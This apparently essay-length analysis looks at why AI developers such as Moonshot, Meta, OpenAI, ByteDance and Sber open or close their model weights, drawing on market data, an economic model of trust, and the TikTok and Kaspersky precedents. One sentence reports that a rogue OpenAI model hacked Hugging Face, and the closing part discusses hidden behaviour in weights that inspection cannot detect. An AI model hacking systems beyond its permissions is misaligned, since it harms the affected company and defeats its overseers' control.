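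K3 is demanding to serve because each customer occupies a lot of hardware for a long time. It produced 32.9 tokens per second, the slowest of six models Taboga compared, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 produced 176.8. It also needed about 130 million output tokens for a set of tests on which the median model used 63 million.

But Moonshot had promised the weights before it ran out of capacity, so the pause cannot have caused the release. The company may have seen the shortage coming, but then it is odd that it stayed the only seller for eleven days and did not bring the release forward once it was turning customers away. Perhaps it wanted those days of exclusive sales, or needed them to sign up hosts.

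Kotasthane and colleagues, of the Takshashila Institution in India, attribute DeepSeek's freeze on new registrations in January 2025 to a planning failure during a sudden surge in demand, rather than to the chip shortage that many people inferred. Moonshot's pause may have the same cause, since few companies keep enough spare machines for a surge as large as Kimi's. Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Meet the American techies*, cite estimates that the Kimi app had more than 930,000 downloads in the week after K3's release, three times as many as the week before.

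Their main objection to the shortage explanation is that Alibaba, which has plenty of chips, has opened the most models. This objection is somewhat weaker because most of those models were small, while Moonshot, with fewer chips, gave away a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. A chip shortage would produce this difference, but so would Alibaba's wish to sell access to its best models.

Moonshot's own history doesn't settle the question either. In February 2024, when its models were closed, Yang told Tencent News that the supply of chips had improved and that he did not expect it to be a major bottleneck for the next year or two. Moonshot released K2's weights within that period, which suggests that something other than a chip shortage prompted the change. But chips could have become scarce by the time of K3.

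Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that limited computing power makes open weights more attractive to Chinese laboratories but does not fully explain why they release them. He said that publishing the weights lets the laboratories draw on computing capacity that other companies have already built.

That is true of K2. For K3, however, large hosts need a contract, and Moonshot could have sent them the weights under the same contract without publishing them. Z.ai has been exploring deals like this for its closed models. A shortage of chips can explain why Moonshot wants hosts, but not why it lets anyone download K3. Publishing the weights also brings in small hosts, companies that run the model themselves, researchers, and volunteers who get it working on other hardware. It also brings the attention that the K2 engineer put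 first.

The weights weren't available during the eleven days of exclusive sales, so anyone who used K3 then was using Moonshot's service. Chan and O'Brien report about 86,000 American downloads of the app in the week after launch, a rise of 387%. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, moved many of his daily tasks to K3 within days. Distrust of a Chinese service didn't stop individuals like these, though their employers and their employers' customers may be more careful.

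### Cursor and Harvey

Two American companies that sell AI tools to professionals have built their own models on Kimi. The first was Anysphere, the San Francisco start-up behind the programming assistant Cursor. In March 2026 it revealed that its Composer 2 model was partly built on Kimi K2.5. The disclosure confirmed speculation that had gone on for some time, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in a Bloomberg Opinion column in the Taipei Times.

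Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, followed in August with Tenet, its first in-house model. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) reported that Harvey identified K3 as the base and described the results as state-of-the-art on complex legal tasks. Chen writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with a clear interest in promoting the story. Tenet is almost exactly the product Yang had imagined a year earlier.

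Companies may have become more willing between March and August to disclose that they used Moonshot's models. Cursor confirmed the origin of its model after others had guessed it, while Harvey named its supplier even though it sells to lawyers, who are about as protective of confidential data as any customers. Harvey also had political reasons to keep quiet. In April two US House committees had written to Airbnb demanding an explanation of its use of Chinese models, and in July the US government had accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to make K3.

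Cursor may have kept silent for reasons other than distrust of China. A company that advertises its own model may prefer not to mention that it began with someone else's, wherever that came from. K3 was also much more famous than K2.5, so Harvey could expect some credit for using it. After Cursor's experience, hiding the origin must also have looked unwise. With only two companies and this many differences between them, the comparison shows at most that by August a firm selling to cautious American professionals thought naming a Chinese model was an acceptable risk.

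As Cursor's case shows, a company can use Chinese weights without its customers knowing, because further training produces a model with a new name. This avoids the embarrassment of association only until someone finds out, and then the secrecy may do more damage than the model. Moonshot's display rule would prevent such secrecy in the largest products, which is awkward for a developer whose name puts some buyers off.

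Moonshot's income from these products is uncertain. Harvey sells an application rather than access to a model, so the K3 licence probably lets it use the weights without an agreement. Moonshot would then earn money from Tenet only if Harvey runs it through a host that pays Moonshot.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that Elon Musk's SpaceX planned to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX's AI business sells access to its Grok models, so if the purchase goes through, any future Cursor model built on K3 would need Moonshot's consent, even though Cursor itself only sells a programming tool.

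### Which companies lost value when K3 appeared

Taboga's October 2026 study, discussed in the first section, compares the market's reactions to K3 and R1. He measured the change in closing prices from 24 to 27 January 2025 for R1, which investors took several days to notice, and from 15 to 17 July 2026 for K3.

| | R1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
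| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) | not listed | −35.1% |

The American market as a whole fell by the same amount both times, but different companies took the heaviest losses. Taboga argues that R1 came with claims of very cheap training, so investors expected the industry to need fewer chips and sold Nvidia. K3 came with no such claims and cost nearly as much to use as the leading American models. It gave customers another good model at the existing price, which hurt the companies most similar to Moonshot. Until then, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model, and MiniMax's M3 had been the only one to take images and video directly. K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 and also accepted images.

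Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax was listed in January 2025, so the comparison cannot show whether R1 would have hurt their shares as badly as K3 did. Taboga also does not adjust for other news, and there was plenty in both windows. Alibaba's shares may have held steady partly because of its stake in Moonshot, which the study does not consider. Tencent News reported that Alibaba led Moonshot's funding round of more than $1 billion in early 2024, and if it still owned those shares, K3's success made them more valuable.

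The K3 window also closed ten days before Moonshot published the weights, so prices reflected a strong new model and a promise to release its weights. A closed K3 would have taken some of Z.ai's customers too. Openness probably made things worse for Z.ai, because a company that is wary of Chinese suppliers and uses GLM through an American host can switch to K3 at the same host without signing up with a new Chinese supplier.

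Taboga's figures give little support to Kotasthane and colleagues' suggestion that Chinese firms open their models to damage American competitors. Futures that track the expected share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5.0% and 1.8%, far less than Z.ai's shares did. These contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, possibly in small volumes, so the exact figures mean little. A free model could still damage the American laboratories slowly, in ways that three days of trading would not show.

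In the days after the launch, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly 100 times its annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June. Fame may currently be worth more to Moonshot than the API sales it loses to hosts. But it has no cloud or shopping business to rely on, so the next strong open model could drive down its shares, as K3 drove down Z.ai's.

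## Meta and OpenAI: open releases by American firms

All the developers discussed so far are Chinese, so they faced foreign distrust of China whether they published a model or kept it closed. American firms are a useful comparison because they have also published weights, even though Western buyers do not avoid models from their country. If they publish them in much the same way, distrust may not be needed to explain open release.

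The comparison is imperfect because foreign buyers also have doubts about American suppliers, especially since a US directive cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026, and many people distrust Meta over privacy. But Western governments have rarely restricted an American AI service because of where its developer is based.

### Why Meta opened Llama and closed Muse Spark

Meta published the weights of its Llama models from 2023 to 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out the business case in an open letter in July 2024. Meta did not sell access to models, so publishing them cost it no revenue. It also did not want its products to depend on a competitor's platform, the way its phone apps depended on Apple's. A private model would also have avoided that dependence, but Zuckerberg argued that Llama would stay competitive only if many outside developers used it and built tools for it,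 as they had with the Linux operating system.

This is the complement explanation applied to a company that uses models in its own products. Cheap, good models improve Meta's apps, which earn money from advertising. PPC Land puts that revenue at $59.36 billion in one quarter of 2026. Meta's licence restricted only its largest rivals, by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get permission.

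A year later Zuckerberg was more hesitant. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reported his warning that the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would force the company to choose what it opened. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model to reason step by step, without publishing the weights.

| Date | Model | Weights | How outsiders could use it |
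|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Llama series | Published | Download, or any host the licence allowed |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Meta's apps; a private API preview for selected partners |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Meta's apps and API |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, a small model | Published | Download; runs on a PC with one graphics card |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed | Meta's API |
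| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Published | Download, or one of seven hosting platforms |

For a few months Meta was more closed than the companies it had criticised. Fortune (2026) noted that Muse Spark was more proprietary than its rivals' paid models, which anyone could buy. Meta said at the time that it hoped to open later versions.

The complement explanation can account for the closure, but only because what Meta sold had changed. Its advertising business still benefited from cheap models in April 2026, but by July Meta was also selling access to Muse Spark, so the claim that publishing cost it no revenue no longer held. However, Meta didn't seem to be after much revenue. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*, a page on a platform that resells model access, lists a version at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, a seventy-fifth of Kimi K3's output price.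 This version has the same weights as the standard Muse Spark 1.2 but costs much less because customers let Meta train on what they send and receive. A customer who runs a downloaded copy gives Meta nothing to train on, which is another reason to keep a model closed.

Meta published Muse Spark Open while still selling access to its models. According to *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token, so two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that others must pay or ask permission. Like Moonshot with K3, Meta may have found a way to publish a large model without giving up all the income from it.

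The catch-up explanation, that lagging firms open their models to get attention, fits less well, because Meta was behind when it closed its models. Llama 4 had disappointed developers in April 2025, and ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) described the company as struggling to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Muse Spark 1.1 still trailed the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic on one coding leaderboard. Meta may have closed its models because it had spent heavily on a new research team and expected to lead soon, but the catch-up explanation becomes hard to disprove if it allows for such expectations.

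The October release looks like catching up. Meta claimed the record only among American open models, and by then three Chinese developers had open models that Reuters described as rivalling the top American systems (*Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

Zuckerberg gave a more mundane explanation in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he signed on 10 August 2026. He wrote that the company would resume some open releases now that its new laboratory was "up and running". On that reading, the closure was a pause of about six months between a model's launch and the publication of its weights. An observer in May 2026 would reasonably have called it the end of Meta's open strategy, which is a good reason to be careful about interpreting Alibaba's weeks-old decision to close Qwen4-Max.

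### OpenAI's smaller open models

OpenAI has been one of the leaders throughout, so the catch-up explanation does not account for its release of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and both came under Apache 2.0, the licence Alibaba used for many Qwen3 models. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, pointed out that the company was keeping its most valuable technology to itself. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a closed model.

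Like Alibaba, OpenAI gives away small models and sells its best one. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger open model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper paid models, on core reasoning tests, and recommends the company's API to developers who want image input or built-in tools. The open models are also compatible with OpenAI's API format, so a programmer can try gpt-oss for free and then move to a paid OpenAI model without rewriting much code.

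There is also a safety reason for this division. Before the release, OpenAI trained a copy of the larger model on biology and hacking data, as an attacker might, and found that it stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. A stronger model might have crossed that threshold. Outsiders would see the same release if OpenAI had limited what it opened for commercial reasons, so gpt-oss is weak evidence of which concern mattered more.

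Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once considered an open release for a reason that none of the four explanations covers. In October 2022 he emailed the board that he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 before the start-up Stability AI or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI. OpenAI didn't go ahead, but the email shows that a leading firm can see open weights as a way to hold back small competitors, and that OpenAI was discussing this before DeepSeek existed.

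### Were these releases a reply to China?

The timing of OpenAI's open release suggests that DeepSeek at least triggered it. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman said in an online Q&A that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open source. Two months later the company announced that it would release an open model. At the August launch, according to Built In, Altman spoke of the world building on an open AI stack made in the United States and "based on democratic values". President Trump had also called on American developers to open more models. News reports were less specific about China, and ScienceAlert described gpt-oss as a challenge to both American and Chinese competitors. Meta was then the main American competitor.

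Altman used OpenAI's open-weight release to promote the company as American, which a Chinese developer cannot do. A Chinese firm may instead publish its weights partly to make buyers overlook its nationality.

Meta's position on China is explicit. Zuckerberg wrote that the United States and its allies should lead the open-source ecosystem, and that American models should win by being better, without restrictions on foreign ones. The press also presented the October release as competition with China, as in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). That competition may explain why Meta returned to open release, but not why it started, since Meta was publishing Llama well before a Chinese open model threatened it.

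Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, with open weights in July 2026, offering an American alternative to Chinese open models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company had trained Inkling from scratch but used data generated by other open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the final phase.

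Inkling is also the clearest American example of the complement explanation. Techzine quotes the company as admitting that the model is not the strongest available, open or closed. The company sells Tinker, a tool for customising open models, and offered Inkling on it from the first day. The investor Tunguz writes in *What does a bare-bones pickup truck have in common*, "The weights are free, but the customization charges rent." With 975 billion parameters, Inkling is too big for most customers to retrain on their own machines, so giving it away poses little threat to Tinker.

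Thinking Machines had paid nothing to train the Qwen models on Tinker. It may have built its own because some customers won't use Chinese weights, or because it wanted to understand its product thoroughly and impress investors who had put in $2 billion. Axios reports that the company is betting on customisation and does not mention China as a motive.

### American buyers also want control

OpenAI explicitly cited buyers' wish to keep control of their data. When the company announced its plan in 2025, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, pointed to growing demand for models that customers could run on their own premises or with "full data control" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By the launch, OpenAI had tested on-premises hosting for data security with early partners including Orange, the French telecoms company, and AI Sweden.

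Customers asked OpenAI for weights even though they could buy its API without embarrassment. Some buyers who run Qwen or GLM on their own machines would presumably have done the same with any supplier's model. Self-hosting may reflect a general reluctance to hand data to anyone, of the sort Z.ai finds among Chinese banks, so it isn't by itself evidence that a buyer distrusts China.

American customers complain about American suppliers too. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, has said that closed providers are too expensive and unclear about how they protect customers' intellectual property, according to Axios. After a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, the company defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because American closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

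The firms said less about security of supply. Zuckerberg's 2024 letter mentioned developers' fear of being locked into a closed vendor, and in July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud firms and open-source groups made a similar argument in a public letter, which Xu and colleagues cite. OpenAI's announcement covers data security but not the risk of losing access, perhaps because an American company does not want to suggest that its own service might be cut off. Meta's answer to distrust of itself, at least for personal AI agents, is a private mode in which it promises that even Meta cannot see what users write. This protects data without publishing weights, but users must trust Meta's promise.

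### What changes when a competitor arrives

If American and Chinese firms open and close models for partly the same reasons, a theory that ignores nationality should explain some of the pattern. The model by Xu and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, has two periods, two developers and one customer, a company such as Cursor that adapts a developer's model into an application. In the first period only one developer, the incumbent, sells. It chooses a fee for each unit of use and a degree of openness, *η*, which covers weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. In the second period a competitor enters with a low fee, and the customer decides whether to switch.

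Openness makes adaptation cheaper. Reaching quality *Q* costs the customer *cQ*²/(1 + *η*), where *c* is a constant, and people use the application more as its quality rises. The customer learns from running the application, and this experience, whose strength is *k*, makes the same developer's next model cheaper to adapt. Openness therefore increases the customer's learning indirectly, by increasing use of the application.

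If no competitor were coming, the incumbent would open completely, since openness would increase use and have no drawback. When a competitor is coming, openness has a drawback because public tools and documentation also make the competitor's model easier to adopt. In the second period both developers open fully and charge the low fee, so the customer compares only its first-period experience with the incumbent, *kQ*₁, and the first-period public knowledge it could take to the competitor, *η*₁. It stays if *kQ*₁ is at least *η*₁.

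That leaves the incumbent with the three strategies outlined in the first section, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest (high fee, full openness, the customer leaves), Defend (high fee, restricted openness, the customer stays) and Dominate (low fee, more openness than under Defend, the customer stays). The first four columns below come from their formulas and one of their sets of illustrative values, in which each unit of use earns the customer 5, the fee is 2.5 or 0.5, *c* is 1 and openness runs from 0 to 1.5. The last column adds distrust, as explained below.

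| Strength of learning, *k* | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Best profit from keeping a distrustful customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 6.7 |

When learning is weak, the incumbent opens fully, with openness at 1.5. At *k* = 0.20, it does slightly better by cutting openness to 0.33 and keeping the customer. At *k* = 0.25, it charges the low fee and raises openness to 1.29.

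Xu and colleagues' model partly fits Meta. In one case they consider, an incumbent merges with its customer, and the merged firm opens fully because nobody inside it can switch to a competitor. Meta was roughly that firm in 2024, when it was building Llama for its own apps. Once it sold access to outside developers, it had customers to lose and a reason to hold something back. But the model doesn't explain why Meta closed Muse Spark three months before it sold access widely, or why it published the weights in October.

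Xu and colleagues deliberately leave out much else. They treat the two developers' models as equally capable, which rules out catching up, and their incumbent has no other business to promote and no shortage of chips. In his 2022 plan, Altman expected an open release to keep competitors out, whereas in their analysis openness helps the competitor that enters. The competitor always enters in the basic version, but in an extension it must pay to do so.

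The economic model also leaves out distrust of a supplier, and the customer picks whichever developer leaves it more profit. To add distrust, suppose the customer expects to lose 2 (an invented figure) on each unit of use if the AI model is completely closed, and that this loss falls steadily to zero at full openness. The customer then uses a restricted model less, learns less about it and is harder to keep. The last column gives the most the incumbent can earn by keeping such a customer with either fee. It is below 7.8 in every row, so a distrusted incumbent opens fully in all three cases, including the two in which a trusted one would not.

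That result supports the credibility explanation, but it depends on the developer collecting the fee. In the economic model, the customer pays the developer for every unit of use, however open the release, because the fee is the price of the developer's own service. A wary American bank would instead take the weights to an American host, and under a licence like R1's the developer would earn nothing from that bank rather than 7.8. Unless the bank would have refused its service anyway, the developer would have done better to stay partly closed and earn 5.2 or 6.7.

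A trusted competitor adds to the difficulty. In the theoretical model, the incumbent's openness helps the competitor only by making the competitor's product easier for the customer to adopt. Thinking Machines got more than that from Moonshot, because it used Kimi K2.5's output to train a model it can sell to customers who would never deal with a Chinese company.

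## ByteDance, Kaspersky and Sber: distrusted firms with other choices or results

When Xu and colleagues add distrust to their economic model, a distrusted developer does best by opening fully. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, keeps its main AI models closed, even though few developers face more suspicion in Washington, where Congress passed a law in 2024 to force the sale of TikTok. That makes ByteDance the most obvious candidate for a counterexample to the credibility explanation.

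### What ByteDance has opened

ByteDance's main models share the Doubao name with its chatbot. According to 杨 (2026), in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, the company launched the Seed 2.1 series in June 2026 through its own Doubao app, TRAE programming tool and Volcano Engine cloud API. Its video generator, Seedance 2.0, is also closed.

The company has published smaller models. ByteDance's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025) announced a 36-billion-parameter language model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. VentureBeat's *TikTok parent company ByteDance releases new open source Seed-OSS-36B model* (2025) reported that the team aimed it at international uses. Two weeks later the American chip company Nvidia was offering it on a trial service, and NVIDIA's *seed-oss-36b-instruct* (2025) lists it for deployment worldwide. An American company was willing to host a ByteDance model less than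 eight months after the US Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok. However, Nvidia benefits from any model that runs on its chips, and a listing does not prove that many people used this one.

ByteDance offered an open model to foreigners and a closed one to its home market, which is roughly what the credibility explanation predicts. But the open model, Seed-OSS, was also modest, so it could equally be a free sample like those Alibaba gives away.

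### Customers at home, video buyers abroad

*ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ByteDance makes about $4 billion a year from AI, the most that any Chinese company has disclosed. The company has not published a breakdown by country, but Zixuan Li of Z.ai, a competitor, told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that he believed ByteDance dominated API sales to Chinese companies. These customers already accept a Chinese supplier's API, so publishing the weights would reassure hardly any of them, and it would let other hosts compete for their business. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) reported that outside hosts handled about 75% of the tokens for Z.ai's open GLM-5 on OpenRouter on one day in September. Losing a much smaller share would be enough to make publishing a bad deal for ByteDance.

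ByteDance is also under little pressure to win over Western companies. Its net profit for the first half of 2026 was five times its yearly AI revenue, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Overseas markets supplied more than 30% of total revenue then, according to 吕 (2026), in *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降*, but most of that came from TikTok, which does not depend on companies trusting ByteDance with their documents. It is therefore plausible that ByteDance keeps Doubao closed because it depends little on Western business buyers, though only a breakdown of its AI sales could confirm this.

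Seedance fits this account less well. TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026) relays a report by the Chinese business news site 36Kr, so a distrusted firm seems to be selling a closed model abroad quite successfully. The overseas buyers may be in Indonesia as easily as in the United States, though, and they may be individuals rather than companies. Buyers also have less to fear with video, because a firm making an advertisement sends little that is confidential and its staff can watch the clip before using it. In the worked example, the buyer would have preferred the distrusted API to the trusted one if the expected loss from data exposure had been below 10 instead of 60.

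The ByteDance case narrows the credibility explanation without refuting it. The explanation applies to a distrusted developer that wants wary customers for work they consider sensitive, and that gives up little revenue elsewhere by publishing its model weights. These conditions make the explanation harder to disprove, which is a reason to set a higher standard for the cases that seem to support it.

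The catch-up explanation fits ByteDance less well. In August 2026, DoNews' *字节Seed* carried a report that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, opposed distillation as a shortcut and insisted on proprietary models built in-house, although this had left ByteDance behind its competitors. ByteDance may not have needed the attention that open release brings, since Doubao had passed 100 million daily users by December 2025.

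This could change if the company starts seeking foreign business customers. Its chief executive, Liang Rubo, said in September that it would put more resources into the enterprise market, according to Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* (2026). If it sold closed Doubao models to many Western companies for work involving their own data, that would be strong evidence against the credibility explanation.

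### Project Texas

ByteDance did need Americans' trust for TikTok, and it spent years and billions of dollars trying to earn it. Its plan, Project Texas, placed the most sensitive parts of TikTok's American business in a new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, founded in July 2022. Under the design Lawfare describes, the subsidiary would control content moderation decisions and access to Americans' data. TikTok would nominate an independent board, which would report to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Oracle, an American cloud company, would supervise the data going in and out.

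The plan addressed fears that Americans' data would reach the Chinese government and that China would secretly influence which videos Americans saw. The second fear is similar to the fear of hidden behaviour in a model. Oracle was also to review TikTok's source code, with 180 days for the first review.

ByteDance would have kept a good deal of control under the proposed agreement. According to the D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that heard TikTok's challenge to the law, ByteDance would still have written all the source code, including the engine that recommends videos, and received some data on American users. Officials doubted that even Oracle could review the code adequately. They also concluded that China could exert influence through the platform's commercial features, which even a line-by-line review would not reveal. TikTok offered a "kill switch", but the government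 could have used it only in limited circumstances. The agreement would "have relied on the Executive Branch trusting ByteDance", which officials were not prepared to do.

The government rejected the Project Texas proposal after more than two years of talks, and in April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok or lose the American market. The appeals court upheld the law in December, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), relying on the data concern alone. Neither court required proof of harm. The government admitted to the appeals court that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, and the judges deferred to its assessment of the risk. The rulings show what American officials were willing to accept, but leave open whether Project Texas would have worked.

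A transfer of ownership settled the dispute over TikTok. BABL AI's *Supreme Court Upholds TikTok Ban Under New U.S. National Security Law* reports that a joint venture took over the American business in January 2026, leaving ByteDance with 19.9%. Oracle manages the data, and the venture oversees an algorithm retrained on American data. When President Trump presented the plan, critics called Oracle's role a rerun of Project Texas, according to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025). The safeguards looked similar to those of Project Texas, but ByteDance no longer owned most of the business.

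### Kaspersky's code centres

Kaspersky, a Moscow company that makes antivirus software, opened "transparency centres" where governments and corporate customers could examine its source code, which addressed the fear of hidden functions. It also stored threat-related data from North American users on servers in Switzerland to address the fear that the data would reach the Russian state.

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus and cybersecurity products anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) notes that antivirus software works at the core of the operating system, with access to everything on the machine, and needs constant updates, which Kaspersky's staff produce in Russia and elsewhere. Even if an inspector approved one version, a later update could add malicious code, or Kaspersky could withhold an update and leave a customer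 exposed. Its leaders could change its data policies at will. Even if its code were clean, the company could tell Russian hackers which devices were running which vulnerable programs. Kaspersky did not dispute that Russian law obliged it to comply with requests from the FSB, the Russian security service.

Kaspersky proposed further safeguards in January 2024, and the department judged that none would be fully effective. The details are in a confidential appendix, so the public cannot tell how officials weighed the code inspections. The ban stopped new sales in July and updates at the end of September. It did not cover training courses and threat reports, which only provide information and give Kaspersky no access to a customer's machine.

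The ban also covers other firms' products that contain Kaspersky software. Officials thought these were riskier because users were less likely to know where the code came from. By the same logic, a model built on Chinese weights and renamed, such as Cursor's, would be a greater worry than one sold openly as Kimi.

### Giving up control of the copy

| Assurance | Fear it addressed | Control the firm kept | What governments decided |
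|---|---|---|---|
| Project Texas | Data reaching China; secret influence over what users see | Writing the code and recommendation engine; access to some American data | The US government rejected it, and Congress required a sale |
| Kaspersky's code centres and Swiss servers | Hidden functions; data reaching Russia | Updates, data policies and deep access to customers' machines | The United States banned the antivirus and cybersecurity products |
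| Published weights, run by the buyer or a domestic host | Data reaching the developer; loss of access | None over the downloaded copy, but full control of later versions | Several governments restricted DeepSeek's app; the Czech agency exempted local copies of its models |

American officials objected to both earlier assurances partly because they would have required monitoring the firm indefinitely. Project Texas was mostly a promise by ByteDance, with Oracle checking that the company kept it. Weights on a bank's own machines need no such monitoring, because the developer cannot push an update to them.

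But officials also objected to who wrote the software. They worried that ByteDance's engineers would still build the recommendation engine and that Kaspersky's engineers could design weaknesses into their code. Publishing a model's weights does not remove that worry.

ByteDance and Kaspersky could hardly have copied the open-weight approach for TikTok and antivirus software. TikTok would soon be useless without new videos and fresh user data, and an antivirus program quickly becomes out of date without updates. A language model, by contrast, stays useful for months after its developer loses all contact with it. The risks were also greater for TikTok, with 170 million American users, and for software with full access to the computers it protected, than for a model on one company's isolated server. Officials who rejected those assurances might therefore have accepted similar ones from a model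 developer.

### Sber's GigaChat

Sber, Russia's largest bank, has gone further than ByteDance by publishing the weights of its biggest models. The United States imposed blocking sanctions on it in April 2022, so it has at least as much distrust to overcome as any Chinese developer. In November 2025 it announced GigaChat Ultra Preview and the smaller Lightning, both trained from scratch mainly for Russian-language tasks (Business Report, 2025). It released both under the MIT licence, which DeepSeek also used for R1.

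Sber evidently wanted foreigners to notice. Mid-East.info also carried the announcement, in which the bank's head of technology, Andrey Belevtsev, said that world-class AI required massive resources and world-class research teams and that Sber had both. His claim, much like the K2 engineer's, is about skill and does not address what a foreign bank might fear from Russian software.

Sber's models are respectable but behind the best open ones. *Sber has released two open-source MoE models* reports that GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, with 702 billion parameters, beat DeepSeek's V3 of March 2025 and a large Qwen3 model on maths and reasoning tests. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra Publicly Released* reports that its successor, with 432 billion parameters, had an average score level with that of DeepSeek's V3.2, and that another AI model acting as judge preferred its answers to GPT-5's 68.7% of the time. By July 2026,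 when GigaChat 3.5 Ultra was available, hosts had listed V3.2 since the previous year, DeepSeek had released V4, and Moonshot was about to launch K3.

Few people seem to have downloaded it. ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5*, the page for these models on Hugging Face, showed 552 downloads of the main version in August 2026, 1,130 of a version in a format popular for running models locally, and just under 2,000 across all five versions. The page does not show where the downloads came from, but even if all of them were foreign, the number would be very small for a flagship. Download counts are a crude measure, since one host can download a model once and serve thousands of customers. For the earlier generation, ai-sage's *GigaChat3* (2025) showed 4,030 downloads of a model with 10 billion parameters and 595 of the one with 702 billion, which suggests that model size also affects downloads.

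The worked example suggests why openness would do little for a weaker model. The open model there did the job as well as its rivals, and the result was worth 100. If a weaker open model's result were worth 75, the buyer would keep 40 after paying 20 for hosting and allowing 15 for hidden behaviour, compared with 45 from the trusted closed API. Publishing the weights removes some reasons to reject a model but doesn't make it better at the job. Sber's position is worse still, because Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek offer the same protection with better models.

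An open model can fail in this way without its developer being distrusted. Meta faced much less distrust in the West, but Llama 4 still disappointed developers.

GigaChat's case doesn't prove that weak performance was the cause, however. Western hosts may have avoided it because of the sanctions, and a model built for Russian has a limited audience abroad. Its best chance of adoption there is probably among Russian speakers in countries such as Kazakhstan, where a company might value fluent Russian more than a higher score on coding tests. A Russian model as good as Kimi K3 would be a much better test. If American hosts refused to serve it, the likely reason would be sanctions or distrust of its origin, because hosts began serving K3 on the day its weights came out.

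## What inspecting the weights cannot show

American officials turned down the assurances from ByteDance and Kaspersky partly because of who wrote the software. Some companies have raised the same objection to Chinese open models, even ones they could run on their own servers. In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, a May 2025 post in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert wrote that people vastly underestimated how many companies could not use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models were Chinese. Some of these companies knew that weights on a private server send nothing back to the developer. They worried that the model would write code with security holes or bring Chinese values into their business systems.

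Lambert admitted that readers would have to trust his hearsay, since companies rarely announce what they have decided not to use. He was also working on OLMo, an American open model that stood to gain from such decisions.

In 2025 Lambert had seen many experiments and few deployments, but that account is now out of date. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the same congressional investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. These examples cover only adopters, so the companies that refused may still be refusing.

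His reasoning has held up better. He thought the models of the time were very likely safe, but that a developer could never fully prove this to a wary company while keeping its training data private. Many people also expected the danger to grow as AI became more important to governments.

### No line to read

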